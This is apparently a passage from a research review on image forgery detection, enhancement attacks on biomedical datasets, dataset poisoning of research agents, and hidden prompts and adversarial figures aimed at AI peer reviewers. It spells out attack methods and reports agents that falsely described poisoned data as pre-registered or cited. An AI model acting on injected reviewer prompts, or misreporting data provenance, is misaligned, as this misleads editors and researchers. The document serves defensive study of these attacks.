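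share of flags that are correct = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Assuming 2% of images are forged and the readers and detectors above perform as they did in their tests, the same formula gives the predictive value of their flags.

| Who or what raises the flag | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, altered blots and tumours | 38.5% | 61.5% | 2.0% |
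| Is It AI, four-lane blots | 95.8% | 54.2% | 4.1% |
| Students with experience, kidney tissue | 69% | 69% | 4.3% |
| Hypothetical detector | 80% | 80% | 7.5% |
| Radiologists, chest X-rays | 45.0% | 92.4% | 10.8% |

The radiologists missed most of the fakes, but their flags are more reliable than the hypothetical detector's because they rarely flagged a real image as fake. When forgeries are rare, specificity matters most. A detector with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 98.4% for half its flags to be correct.

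Papers contain many images, so false positives add up. If a paper has 20 authentic images and a detector with 80% specificity judges each one independently, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%.

The hypothetical detector could still be a reasonable way to choose which images to inspect. If a journal's staff inspected the 2,120 flagged images by hand, they would find 160 of the 200 forgeries, and only 0.5% of the unflagged images would be forged. But they would also look at about 12 authentic images for each forged one, so a flag alone would be a terrible reason to accuse an author.

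The 2% is an assumption, since nobody knows what share of images are fake. Hartung and colleagues cite screening studies that found suspect reuse or manipulation in 0.6% to 8.6% of papers, but these studies counted papers rather than images and date from 2018 or earlier, before current image generators. That share also depends heavily on where the images come from. If an editor has good reason to think that half the images in a batch are fake, 80% of the same detector's flags will be correct. Results from tests with equal numbers of real and fake images apply to such a batch.

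### Tests on scientific figures

Most detectors are trained on faces, landscapes and other everyday pictures. In *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on figures from papers, using 72,965 real figures and 150,807 made with Nano Banana Pro and GPT-image-1.5. Without further training, none detected more than 15.3% of the synthetic figures, and most classified nearly every figure as real.

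The paper reports a headline average accuracy of 53.68% for LGrad, the best untrained detector. This overstates LGrad's performance because it gives real and synthetic figures equal weight, while the averages for most of the other detectors count the two generators separately and so give synthetic figures twice the weight. LGrad correctly identified 98.9% of the real figures but only 8.5% of the synthetic ones.

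Training detectors on scientific figures helped a great deal, but mostly with figures from the generator used in training. Detectors trained on Nano Banana figures caught 83.3% of Nano Banana figures on average and 48.7% of GPT figures. Detectors trained on GPT figures caught 87.5% of GPT figures and 26.1% of Nano Banana figures. The detectors probably learn fine pixel patterns that are specific to one generator. The best detector trained on figures from both generators reached 95.58% average accuracy, but forgers can use other generators.

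Ordinary file handling can erase such patterns too. When the team saved the test figures as JPEGs at quality 95, a light and rarely noticeable compression, that best detector fell from 95.58% to 71.60%. Another fell from 93.96% to 50.49% after the team added strong noise. Published figures have usually been compressed and resized several times, so the clean-image results overstate how well the detectors would work on a published PDF. The test set also doesn't closely match a biology laboratory's images, because almost two thirds of its diagrams concern AI topics.

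*AEGIS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested people and AI models on images from biomedical papers and 25 image generators. People were right 44.2% of the time when asked whether an image was authentic, partly AI-made or wholly AI-made, with "not sure" also allowed. For 11 of the generators, the models averaged below 50% accuracy. Partial edits were harder to spot than wholly generated images, and images of stained tissue were harder to judge than charts. The models did best at judging whether lettering was AI-made (84.74% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview), which is little help with a micrograph that has no lettering.

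The highest accuracy in that benchmark at telling real images from forged ones was 79.54%, from a detector called AIDE. But its macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for real and forged images, was only 44.74%. Both scores are consistent with a detector that calls nearly every image forged, because about four in five images in the test set are. AIDE was also one of the nine detectors tested in SciFigDetect, where it made the opposite error and labeled most of the synthetic figures as real. A user therefore can't correct for a detector's bias without first testing it on the kind of image in question.

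A newer benchmark from August 2026, *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, covers GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2. It also found that existing detectors performed worse on images from the latest generators, though it uses general images rather than scientific figures.

General vision-language models can also be used, since they can at least consider whether an image makes sense. *THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them with 4,054 questions on five kinds of fraud: joining parts of different images, copying a region within an image, generating content with AI, reusing an image as if it were new, and writing text that contradicts the image. GPT-5 did best with 56.15%. This score penalises uneven performance, so it isn't the share of correct answers. It recognised 72.73% of the copied regions but only 44.26% of the AI-generated content. InternVL3.5-8B, a small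 open model, recognised 67% of the AI-generated content.

Reused images were harder to detect when the forger had disguised them. GPT-5's F1 score fell from 38% with one edit, such as a rotation or a change of scale, to 17% with three. The benchmark also has 152 real cases from retracted papers, and GPT-5 correctly identified 43.64% of the spliced or copied images among them. These cases mostly involve older techniques because few confirmed cases of AI-generated fraud are public. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, so the scores are probably out of date, but the benchmark would be easy to run again.

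### Why duplicate finders miss generated images

Many people who check published papers for fraud rely on software that looks for reused images. Imagetwin and Proofig compare the images in a paper with each other and with a database of millions of published images, according to Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026). Matching images from supposedly different experiments are strong evidence of fraud or a mistake, and anyone can confirm the match by looking at them side by side.

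A wholly generated image has no earlier copy to match. The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik, who is known for finding duplicated images, told Times Higher Education that both tools "have trouble" with AI images. The tools often miss AI images or flag them with low confidence, and they sometimes flag low-contrast images that are probably genuine, from older papers.

Software that finds duplicate images might catch an altered copy of a published image by matching the unchanged parts to the original. Luo and colleagues made all their forgeries from published images, but they tested only AI detectors on them. If a forger starts with an unpublished image from their own laboratory, a duplicate finder has no published original to match.

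Software can be very good at finding reuse. *Rescind* (Nandi and Natarajan, 2026) presents a set of 581,865 biomedical images, most of them synthetic forgeries made by duplicating, splicing or removing parts of real images. Nandi and Natarajan filtered out the fakes that were easy to recognise and used the set to train a detector, Integscan. They tested it on duplications from real papers using the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Integscan scored 0.793 for duplication within an image, against 0.569 for the best earlier method, and 0.776 for duplication across images, against 0.438. Another table gives an F1 of 97% on the across-image duplications, which is hard to reconcile with 0.776, so the lower figure is safer to quote.

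That result doesn't apply to wholly generated images, because the test contained only duplications. It may not apply to unfamiliar kinds of image either. When Nandi and Natarajan left one kind out of the training data and tested on it, the F1 score fell from 78.9% on the full set to between 63.4% and 72.1%, depending on which kind they left out.

AI detectors, in turn, can miss images forged without AI. Fading one band of a blot in an ordinary photo editor leaves no trace of a generator and creates no duplicate, so both kinds of tool could miss it. An AI detector might also flag a real micrograph because an honest researcher used AI to remove noise from it. The computer scientist Jinjin Gu told Times Higher Education that "detecting AI involvement is not the same as detecting fraud" and recommended checking where an image came from. Luo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and want journals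 to require the uncropped originals.

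## Can an altered dataset make honest analysis find a false result?

An altered dataset can lead an analyst to a false result even if the analyst makes no mistake. A forged blot contains its false result in one picture, which a suspicious reader can examine. In an enhancement attack, someone changes every sample in a dataset slightly, so that no single sample looks wrong but an analysis of the whole set finds a false pattern. In indirect data poisoning, an attacker publishes a corrupted dataset that research agents then pick up. Researchers have made both attacks work on tables of numbers, but apparently not yet on research images.

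### Pushing each sample towards its own label

Rosenblatt, Dadashkarimi and Scheinost (2023), in *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning*, developed the attack for classifiers, which sort samples into groups such as patients and healthy people. They assume that the attacker controls the whole dataset, as researchers do before they publish their data. The attack has four steps:

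1. Split the samples into equal parts, say ten.
2. Set one part aside and train a classifier on the other nine.
3. Change each sample in the part set aside by a small amount, in the direction that makes the classifier more confident of that sample's recorded label.
4. Repeat this with each of the other parts until every sample has moved.

The change in step 3 is an adversarial perturbation that moves the model's prediction towards the recorded label, whereas the usual kind moves it away. A linear classifier scores each sample with a weighted sum, so the direction of the change is its list of weights, w. If x is a person's data and ε sets the size of the change, the attacker replaces x with x + εw for each patient and with x − εw for each healthy person.

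### Why cross-validation confirms the false pattern

Analysts use cross-validation to catch models that have only memorised their training data. They train a model on nine tenths of the people in the dataset, test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat until every tenth has been the test group. A model that has learned chance quirks of its training group will do no better than guessing on people it hasn't seen.

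Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of patients and healthy people, with 35,778 measurements per person, none of them related to the illness. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the measurements are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. An unseen person's score, w·x, then averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so the classifier is right half the time. If the attacker uses ε = 3, a patient's score becomes

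w·(x + 3w) = w·x + 3(w·w) = w·x + 3.

Patients' scores now centre on +3 and healthy people's on −3, so 99.9% of them fall on the correct side of zero. The typical change to any one measurement is only 3/√35,778 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6% of its normal variation between people.

The analyst doesn't know the attacker's weights, but training a new model on the altered data will produce similar ones. With ten parts, any two of the attacker's training sets share eight ninths of their people, so their weights are similar and the pushes go in roughly the same direction. The analyst's model learns that direction from nine tenths of the altered data, and the people in the remaining tenth have moved along it too. Even if the cosine of the angle between the analyst's weights and the push were only eight ninths, the scores would shift by about 2.7 and accuracy would be 99.6%.

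So cross-validation correctly finds that the pattern holds for unseen people in the file, but the pattern is not true of the patients. Another standard test, shuffling the labels and repeating the analysis, should miss the alteration for the same reason. Accuracy would drop to chance, just as it does when an effect is real.

The attack resembles data leakage, an error in which information about the people in the test set gets into training. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, studied this error in brain data. Leakage usually happens in the analyst's code, where a careful reader can find it. In an enhancement attack the analyst's code is clean, because the attacker has already used the other people's labels to decide how to move each sample.

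### Brain scans from 245 people

Rosenblatt and colleagues tested the attack on functional MRI scans of 245 people at rest. They divided each brain into 268 regions and calculated how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together, which gives 268 × 267 / 2 = 35,778 numbers per person. The classifiers had to sort people into four groups: no diagnosis (117 people), schizophrenia (46), bipolar disorder (44) and ADHD (38).

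Before the attack, accuracy was about 50%, hardly better than the 47.76% that a program would get by answering "no diagnosis" every time. Afterwards, a support vector machine, logistic regression and a small neural network each reached 99%. The researchers measured this with fresh cross-validation, as an unsuspecting recipient of the data would. Data altered using one type of model also raised the accuracy of the other two, so an attacker doesn't need to know which of these models the analyst will choose.

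The researchers repeated the attack on a second dataset of 1,126 young people, where the task was to predict self-reported sex, and on a larger network designed for brain data.

| Task and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Four diagnoses, three models | about 50% | 99% |
| Four diagnoses, BrainNetCNN | 41.10% | 79.31% |
| Sex, support vector machine | 79.40% | 100% |
| Sex, logistic regression | 79.13% | 100% |
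| Sex, small neural network | 76.47% | 99.91% |

The sex-prediction test involves a different kind of fraud, because the original data already contained a real pattern and the attack exaggerated it. A reviewer may find an exaggerated result harder to question than one with no basis in the original data.

The altered diagnosis data had a correlation of 0.99 with the original, but this is weak evidence that a classifier's result can be trusted, because the correlation reflects the typical change per measurement, while a classifier adds up all 35,778 changes. In the worked example above, the correlation would be above 0.999 and the result would still be false. The same group's earlier paper, *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* (2023), introduced the attack on models that predict quantities instead of categories. It also found a correlation of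 0.99 between the altered and original data, and the changes did not affect other analyses of the same data, so a researcher who checked that familiar results still held would have found nothing wrong.

Rosenblatt and colleagues also altered the data so that one method would beat another. They shifted each sample in a direction that helped the neural network, after removing the part of that direction that would also have helped its competitor. The network then beat the simpler models by up to 17%, although there was no difference on the original data. The same technique could make BrainNetCNN look better than the small network (85.43% against 52.33%) or worse (80.16% against 99.27%). A company could use it to make its own product win a benchmark.

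### Why sharing the data and code doesn't expose it

Journals and funders ask researchers to share data and code so that others can check their results. If a researcher shares an enhanced dataset, anyone who runs the code gets 99% again. Rerunning the code reproduces the calculation but doesn't show what happened to the data before publication.

Comparing the shared file with the original would expose the changes, but often only the attacker has the original. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest software that records every change to a dataset, but note that someone could alter the data before the recording begins. They therefore prefer repeating the study on independent data.

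Checking a result on a second dataset helps only if the attacker hasn't altered that dataset too. An earlier version of *Enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* reported a third attack that raised accuracy by up to 38% when a model trained on one dataset predicted another. The published version leaves that experiment out, so this result is weaker evidence than the rest, but it is still a good reason to get the second dataset from people with no connection to the first.

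### Would it work on images?

Rosenblatt and colleagues altered the connectivity numbers that software had already calculated from the scans. They expect the attack to work less well on raw scans. One likely reason is that processing steps such as smoothing blend neighbouring points, which would partly cancel out a fine pattern before the connectivity numbers were calculated.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole attack on a set of research images, but work on everyday photographs has tested its parts separately. *Amicable Aid* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) altered images to make networks more likely to label them correctly. The accuracy of three networks on two standard collections rose to 100%, from between 69% and 79%, with changes that the paper describes as imperceptible. But the networks stayed the same, whereas an honest analyst would train a new one. Finding one fixed pattern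 that helped many images was much harder.

The evidence that a newly trained network learns a planted pattern comes from attempts to protect people's photographs from being used without permission. The owner adds a faint pattern to every image, chosen according to the image's label. A network trained on these images learns the patterns and fails on ordinary photographs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found that these patterns are extremely simple. A linear model sorted four kinds of pattern by label with 100% accuracy and a fifth with 91.5%, but reached only 49.9% on the original images. Patterns that the team generated in seconds, without optimisation, worked as well as ones that took dozens of hours.

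In those experiments the test images were clean, so the networks did badly. If someone planted the patterns in a whole dataset, the test images would contain them too, and the same networks should score very well. This is an inference from two sets of results. A team can check for planted patterns by testing its trained model on images from a laboratory with no link to the dataset. If accuracy drops sharply, the model may have learned a planted pattern, although a different microscope or stain can cause the same drop.

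*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) offers another possible check. It proves that some of these patterns make a dataset linearly separable, meaning that a linear model can sort it perfectly, and proposes using simple networks to detect such patterns. This makes sense for a collection like the one Yu and colleagues used, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each. The check would be useless for 200 micrographs of a million pixels each, because a linear model with far more weights than samples can almost always sort its training data perfectly, whatever the labels are.

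A small change to one image has little effect on a program that only measures brightness, but small changes across a whole dataset can still produce a false result. Suppose a study has 100 images of treated cells and 100 of untreated cells, with an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. If someone brightens every treated image by 2 levels out of 255 and darkens every untreated one by 2, the group averages differ by 4. The standard error of that difference is 10 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 1.41, so t ≈ 2.8 and p ≈ 0.005. Most readers would take that as a small but real effect.

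### Poisoned datasets that agents find for themselves

In an enhancement attack, somebody still has to publish the dataset and persuade people to use it. Gyevnár and colleagues tested whether research agents would find and use a corrupted dataset without anyone pointing them to it. They used Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent received research questions on five topics:

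- immigration and fertility in Europe
- discrimination in hiring
- police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia
- the safety of self-driving cars in California
- whether using generative AI reduces people's motivation in later tasks

One researcher altered the datasets and another wrote the questions independently. None of the questions mentioned a dataset.

For each topic, the team made one version that contradicted the original finding and another that exaggerated it. They changed values, added invented records, created a supplementary dataset, or combined these methods, and always added a misleading description. The real Philadelphia data ended in mid-2018, for example, so they invented records up to the end of 2024. Comparing such a file with the original can't show that the added records are false, because the original doesn't cover those years.

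The agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84.22% of the 450 runs. Its false results reached the agent's statistics or conclusions without any caveat or detection in 49.56% of all runs, and with a caveat or a partial warning in another 9.78%. Counting partial successes, the attack worked about equally well whether the dataset contradicted the finding (60.44%) or exaggerated it (58.22%).

Gemini accepted the false results without reservation in 62.0% of runs, Claude in 55.3% and Codex in 31.3%. The rate varied by topic, from 35.6% for self-driving cars to 68.9% for AI and motivation. The researchers suggest that agents were easier to mislead on newer questions, where they had weaker expectations about the answer. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the runs, and its scores agreed well with a human's on a sample of 45 runs.

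Agents flagged a problem in 27 runs (6%). In 23 of these they blamed an error in the study's methods or reporting, and they recognised deliberate manipulation in only 4. Sometimes agents made the false data look more credible. One wrongly described the poisoned dataset as pre-registered, and another claimed that a peer-reviewed paper about the original data had cited the poisoned version. When agents found both versions, they sometimes criticised the original and accepted the altered copy, whose description included a claim that the original had methodological problems.

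When a longer question asked for critical analysis, the share of runs with a poisoned conclusion fell from 61.33% to 26.67%. This seemed to be mostly because agents downloaded the poisoned dataset less often, and some dropped it later as unsuited to the methods the question asked for. They did not get noticeably better at recognising false data, and the detection rate stayed below 10%.

These rates depend on the agent finding the file. The researchers told the agents to start with a search tool that covered four data platforms, including the team's private repositories. They think this probably didn't affect retrieval much, because each search returned many datasets. On the open internet, an attacker would still have to get the dataset to rank well in searches.

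### A persona and an audit

The team then tested two defences that anyone can add to an agent's instructions. One told the agent to be an intellectually honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The other added a data provenance audit, in which the agent ran five checks on each dataset and combined the results into a risk score. Each condition had 150 runs.

| Outcome | Plain question | Scientist persona | Persona and audit |
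|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the poisoned data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False results got through, with or without caveats | 77.33% | 55.33% | 8.67% |
| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.67% | 77.33% |

With the persona, false results still got through without any caveat in 16.67% of runs. With the audit, this happened in none of the 150 runs, though in 13 of them false results got through with a caveat or a partial warning. The true rate of false results without a caveat could still be around 2% with the audit, but the difference is large. Judging by the table, this seems to be because the persona made agents more suspicious of their conclusions after they had used the data, while the audit often stopped them from using it.

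The five checks were whether credible papers had used the dataset, whether it had signs of popularity such as stars and downloads, whether its numbers contained obvious anomalies, whether it agreed with other datasets on the topic, and whether someone might have manipulated it on purpose. For each check, Gyevnár and colleagues calculated an odds ratio, the factor by which a worse result multiplies the odds that the agent would rate the dataset as high-risk. The last column applies each ratio to a dataset that would otherwise have had a 1% chance of a high-risk rating.

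| Check | Odds ratio | 1% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other datasets | about 648 | 87% |
| Statistical anomalies | about 145 | 59% |
| Use in credible papers | about 33 | 25% |
| Popularity | about 30 | 23% |

The fifth check was not among the strongest predictors, and the team thinks its main effect may have been to make agents consider manipulation at all.

The same agent scored the individual checks and then the overall risk, so the odds ratios reflect which checks it relied on, not which ones would best catch poisoned data on their own. Measuring that would require running the audit with one check removed at a time. The ranking is still plausible, because an attacker can write a convincing description or inflate a download count but can't easily change other people's data.

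An attacker who knew about the audit could try to beat its strongest check by uploading several mutually consistent altered datasets. Gyevnár and colleagues uploaded only one poisoned version at a time and acknowledge that more advanced attacks may need further defences.

Detection also rose by 41.33 percentage points with the persona and 18.67 with the audit when the researchers counted a run as flagged if any of the three agents had flagged it. The agents tended to miss different cases. The audit wrongly advised against genuine datasets in three runs (2%), each time because the data contained real anomalies. This mistake does much less harm than wrongly flagging an author's image as forged, because the agent can usually pick another dataset.

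Agents may need explicit instructions to look for anomalies, even glaring ones. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) gave agents a manuscript to review along with fabricated data in which the final digits of all the results were identical. Only Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 noticed. In tests by Gyevnár and colleagues, the same combination accepted poisoned data without reservation in 55.3% of runs, so an agent that notices one kind of anomaly may still accept other bad data.

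### What would carry over to image repositories

All five poisoned datasets were tables. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that their topics lack the firm consensus found in much of natural science, which may have made the agents easier to steer. They expect that poisoning image collections may be more difficult but also harder to detect.

An altered dataset would probably reach an agent the same way. The agent searches for images by title and description, and it usually learns what each image shows from folder names or an accompanying table. An attacker could therefore swap the labels "treated" and "untreated" without changing a pixel. The images would be genuine and the measurements correct, but the conclusion would be reversed. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), which tests how data analysis agents cope with corrupted evidence, includes such a swap and notes that checking whether the numbers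 are plausible can't resolve all such errors.

The audit would probably work less well on images. Agents relied most on checking agreement with other datasets, which works well for fertility rates because countries report them in the same units. The brightness of a fluorescent image depends on the microscope, the exposure time and the dye, so results from two honest laboratories may differ more than an honest result differs from a manipulated one. Comparing ratios or effect sizes would be fairer, but often few comparable studies exist. The check for anomalies would also have to cover the pixels or measurements, since the ranges and averages of a table of file names reveal very little.

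If an attacker alters a copy of a public image collection, software can compare it file by file with the original and list every image that differs, even by a single pixel. This works only if the agent finds the original and treats it as more reliable, which agents in the experiment sometimes failed to do. The comparison can't expose manipulation in new images or changes that the collection's first publisher made.

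Popularity and citations are poor evidence that an image collection is reliable, even when nobody is attacking it. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, a collection of more than 2,900 children's faces, half of them labelled autistic, came from websites about autism, with no way to confirm any child's diagnosis. At least 90 publications cited a version of it. Kaggle, a data-sharing site, had removed the original, but other users had posted copies.

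Gibson, White and colleagues, in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, criticised two tabular Kaggle datasets on stroke and diabetes whose origins are unclear. QUT (2026), the university that led the work, reports that 125 peer-reviewed studies had used them. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026), researchers justified using the stroke data in a new preprint by saying that more than 100 articles had used it, a figure they took from the team's criticism. An agent that counted citations without reading them could make the same mistake.

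## Can a doctored figure sway an AI peer reviewer?

A false result that isn't caught during analysis still has to pass peer review, and AI models now do part of that reviewing. In a 2026 test, small pixel changes to figures raised the scores that open models gave to papers. Nobody appears to have shown this effect in the commercial models that reviewers are most likely to use, and most of the evidence about those models concerns hidden text.

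### Where models review papers

Official AI reviews are still unusual. AAAI, a large AI conference, added an AI-written review to every paper's human reviews for its 2026 meeting, according to Lin (2026) in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*. Those reviews contain no scores. Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* that the conferences ICML and NeurIPS are also adding AI reviews, but the conferences' own rules don't support this. ICML let some of its 2026 reviewers use language models to understand papers and polish their reviews, and banned them for the rest. NeurIPS 2026 prohibits reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots. In July 2025, the publisher Elsevier banned AI in peer review, while Springer Nature allowed limited use with disclosure.

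Unofficial use is much more common. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers used AI tools for peer review, often against guidance. To catch such use, ICML's organisers hid an instruction in every submitted PDF that told a model to put two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, into its review. They describe the results in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). The method exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model, and the organisers rejected 497 papers as a result. It mostly catches people who upload the PDF and copy out the answer, so 795 is a minimum.

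### Why text checks miss figures

A chatbot may receive a PDF as extracted text, as pictures of the pages, or as both. White text on a white page survives extraction but is invisible in a picture, whereas a perturbed figure has no effect on a model that gets only the text.

Defending an AI reviewer against hidden prompts can expose it to doctored figures. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Publish to Perish* that software which reads text off the visible page would block hidden prompts but lose the figures. A journal that gave the model page images instead would keep the figures, along with any errors or manipulation in them.

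Some checks compare the text stored in a file with the text visible on the page. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, describe one such tool, PhantomLint, which treats a mismatch as a sign of hidden content. Perturbing a figure adds no words, so the two versions still match. A figure can also contain a written instruction, as the clinical tests showed, and *When AI reviews science* (2026) lists images among the places where authors can put one.

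### Instructions added to 1,136 papers

Zhao and colleagues built PaperGuard, a benchmark released in June 2026, from 605 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR and 531 from F1000Research, which covers biomedicine and physics. They chose papers that human reviewers had leaned towards rejecting, which left plenty of room for scores to rise. Each model wrote a review, tagged its comments as positive or negative, and scored eight aspects of the paper from 1 to 10. It then reviewed a copy with one of 12 versions of an instruction to be favourable added.

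The researchers counted an attack as successful if it raised the overall score by at least one point. Attacks succeeded in 80% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 72% with GPT-4o and 68% with GPT-4.1. Success rates for five open models ranged from 46% to 76%, and the lowest was for a model that often failed to produce a review in the required format. All of these models now have successors.

Claude's eight scores rose by a total of 14.14 points, about 1.8 per aspect. The paper gives the largest possible change as 80 points, but it is 72 because scores start at 1.

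The attack mainly worked by suppressing criticism. Claude's reviews lost 2.62 negative comments on average and gained 1.13 positive ones, while GPT-4o's lost 1.37 and gained 0.13. The scoring rules probably turned missing criticism into higher marks. They capped an aspect at 7 if it had a notable weakness and took off a point for each further one. An aspect with three weaknesses could get at most 5, so a review that left out two of them could give it 7 without adding any praise. Without these rules, scores might rise less, but an editor still wouldn't see the missing criticism. Missing criticism is also the more likely harm at AAAI, whose AI reviews have no scores.

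The paper is inconsistent about where the instruction went. Its description places the instruction at the beginning or end of the paper under review, but its formula adds it to the reviewer's own prompt, which the attacker supposedly can't change. If the team followed the formula, the 80% is probably too high, because developers train models to prioritize that prompt over a document.

### Figures with computed pixel changes

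The researchers tested the figure attacks on 120 of the papers and three small open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They had full access to the models' weights, so they could compute which pixel changes would raise the score. They used projected gradient descent, a variant called Auto-PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the Carlini–Wagner method, which looks for the smallest total change that works. The table gives the average rise in the sum of the eight scores.

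| Model that reviewed the perturbed figure | Projected gradient descent | Auto-PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used to compute the changes | 11.14 to 12.78 | 12.71 to 14.11 | 9.17 to 9.91 |
| The same model, after resizing and JPEG compression (average of three) | 8.91 | 9.86 | 7.02 |
| Another model of about the same size | 9.83 to 12.53 | not reported | 6.27 to 8.10 |
| An open model with 24 to 32 billion parameters | 7.38 to 8.92 | not reported | 4.97 to 6.11 |

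The headline effect of 14.11 points is less than two points per aspect, but it is about as large as the effect of written instructions on Claude. Nearly three quarters of the effect remained after resizing and compression, so ordinary file handling is not a reliable defence. The team did not test converting whole PDF pages to images, which would usually shrink each figure much more.

The transfer results matter most for a real attacker, who can't see inside the reviewer's model. On the larger models the rise was at most 8.92, or 1.1 points per aspect. Zhao and colleagues conclude that attackers can "reliably manipulate other state-of-the-art multimodal reviewers", but they tested transfer only on open models, not on Claude, Gemini or GPT models. The ETH Zurich team did mislead commercial models with perturbed photographs, so transfer to a commercial reviewer is plausible. But that team needed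 much stronger changes for pictures with a lot of text, and a reviewer's model can also use the text of the paper.

The attack optimised the score directly, so the perturbation may have raised it by acting as a general signal of quality, without making the model misread the data. LLaVA, one of the three models, received each figure at 336 by 336 pixels. The labels of a figure with many panels would be hard to read at that size, so LLaVA's review probably depended little on the data. The results also lack a comparison with random noise of the same strength, which would show how much of the rise came from the computed pattern.

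Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, found a similar weakness in models that rate pictures for quality or safety. Their strongest attack made the model more likely to answer "yes" to simple questions about a picture, and it raised scores under three ways of judging. Those models weren't reviewing papers, but the result fits the idea that a perturbation can push a model towards approval in general.

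A forger may not need any of this. If someone fades a band so that a blot shows a sixfold increase, an AI reviewer that reads the blot correctly will count it in the paper's favour. PaperGuard didn't include forged results, but experienced researchers couldn't pick out forged blots, so forgery may well be the easiest way to sway a reviewer with a figure.

### PaperGuard's defences

Zhao and colleagues recommend a defence that splits a paper into passages and individual figures. It converts each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar content, and searches for the pieces closest to a stored collection of known attacks. A language model then checks these matches, and the software flags the paper only if the model finds a real attempt to manipulate the review. The team compared this defence with asking a language model directly whether the paper contained an attack.

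| Test | Search by pieces: attacks caught / clean papers flagged | Asking a model: attacks caught / clean papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 92.9% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Manipulated figures | 90.3% / "0.10" | 90% / 100% |
| Computed strings of nonsense text | 95% / 2% | 75% / 8% |
| Reworded instructions | 100% / 5% | 95% / 0% |
| 17 real papers with hidden prompts | 100% / 0% | 64.7% / 0% |

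When asked, a model flagged every clean paper in the first two tests and hardly any in the other three. A method's false positive rate shouldn't vary that much on its own, so the difference probably comes from how the team worded the question or set up each test.

The paper's introduction claims zero false positives, which is true of the first test but not of the next three. The rate for images, "0.10", is also ambiguous. The table gives the model's 100% as "1.00", which suggests that "0.10" means 10%. But it gives the share of attacks that the search missed as "9.68", a percentage, which suggests that "0.10" means 0.1%. The accuracy column doesn't settle it, because the row for asking a model implies that about 60% of the test items were clean, while the row for another method implies at least 72%.

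The difference matters. If 100 of 10,000 submitted papers contain a manipulated figure, the search would catch about 90 of them and wrongly flag either 10 honest papers or 990.

It's also unclear what the last step would find in a perturbed figure, which contains no instruction. The researchers could count a figure as caught if the closest stored pattern came from the right family of attacks. But the search always returns a closest pattern, even for a clean figure, so this criterion is a weak test of whether the method can distinguish perturbed figures from clean ones.

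A warning in the reviewer's prompt about hidden instructions lowered the attack success rate by at most 5 percentage points on three models. It also lowered the total scores of clean papers by 2.8 to 4.05 points.

### Hidden prompts in real manuscripts

In July 2025, Lin found 18 papers on the preprint server arXiv with instructions to AI reviewers hidden in white text and tiny type. The same searches found none on four other preprint servers, including bioRxiv and medRxiv. Eighteen is a minimum, because authors can hide a prompt in the submitted version and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Some authors defended the prompts as traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defense because all the prompts asked for praise or acceptance, when a neutral instruction would have caught those reviewers just as well.

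*Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested one prompt of each of four types on 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, with three reviews per paper. The table gives the change in the average score on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Type of hidden prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with no prompt | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 |
| Command to write only praise | −0.11 | +0.67 | +0.05 |
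| Advice that the model should recommend acceptance | +0.04 | +0.93 | +0.82 |
| Both of these together | +1.91 | +2.80 | +0.20 |
| Detailed instructions that look like reviewing guidelines | +0.68 | +1.39 | +1.24 |

GPT-5 largely ignored the blunt command but not the imitation guidelines. The researchers suggest this is because its training covers the best-known wording. When a model rewrote the prompt over up to three rounds, GPT-5's average score reached 6.99, and Gemini's and DeepSeek's averages rose above 9.7. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to look for manipulation before scoring each paper, it detected 99% of the rewritten prompts, but only 24% of the prompts that a model had written to avoid detection.

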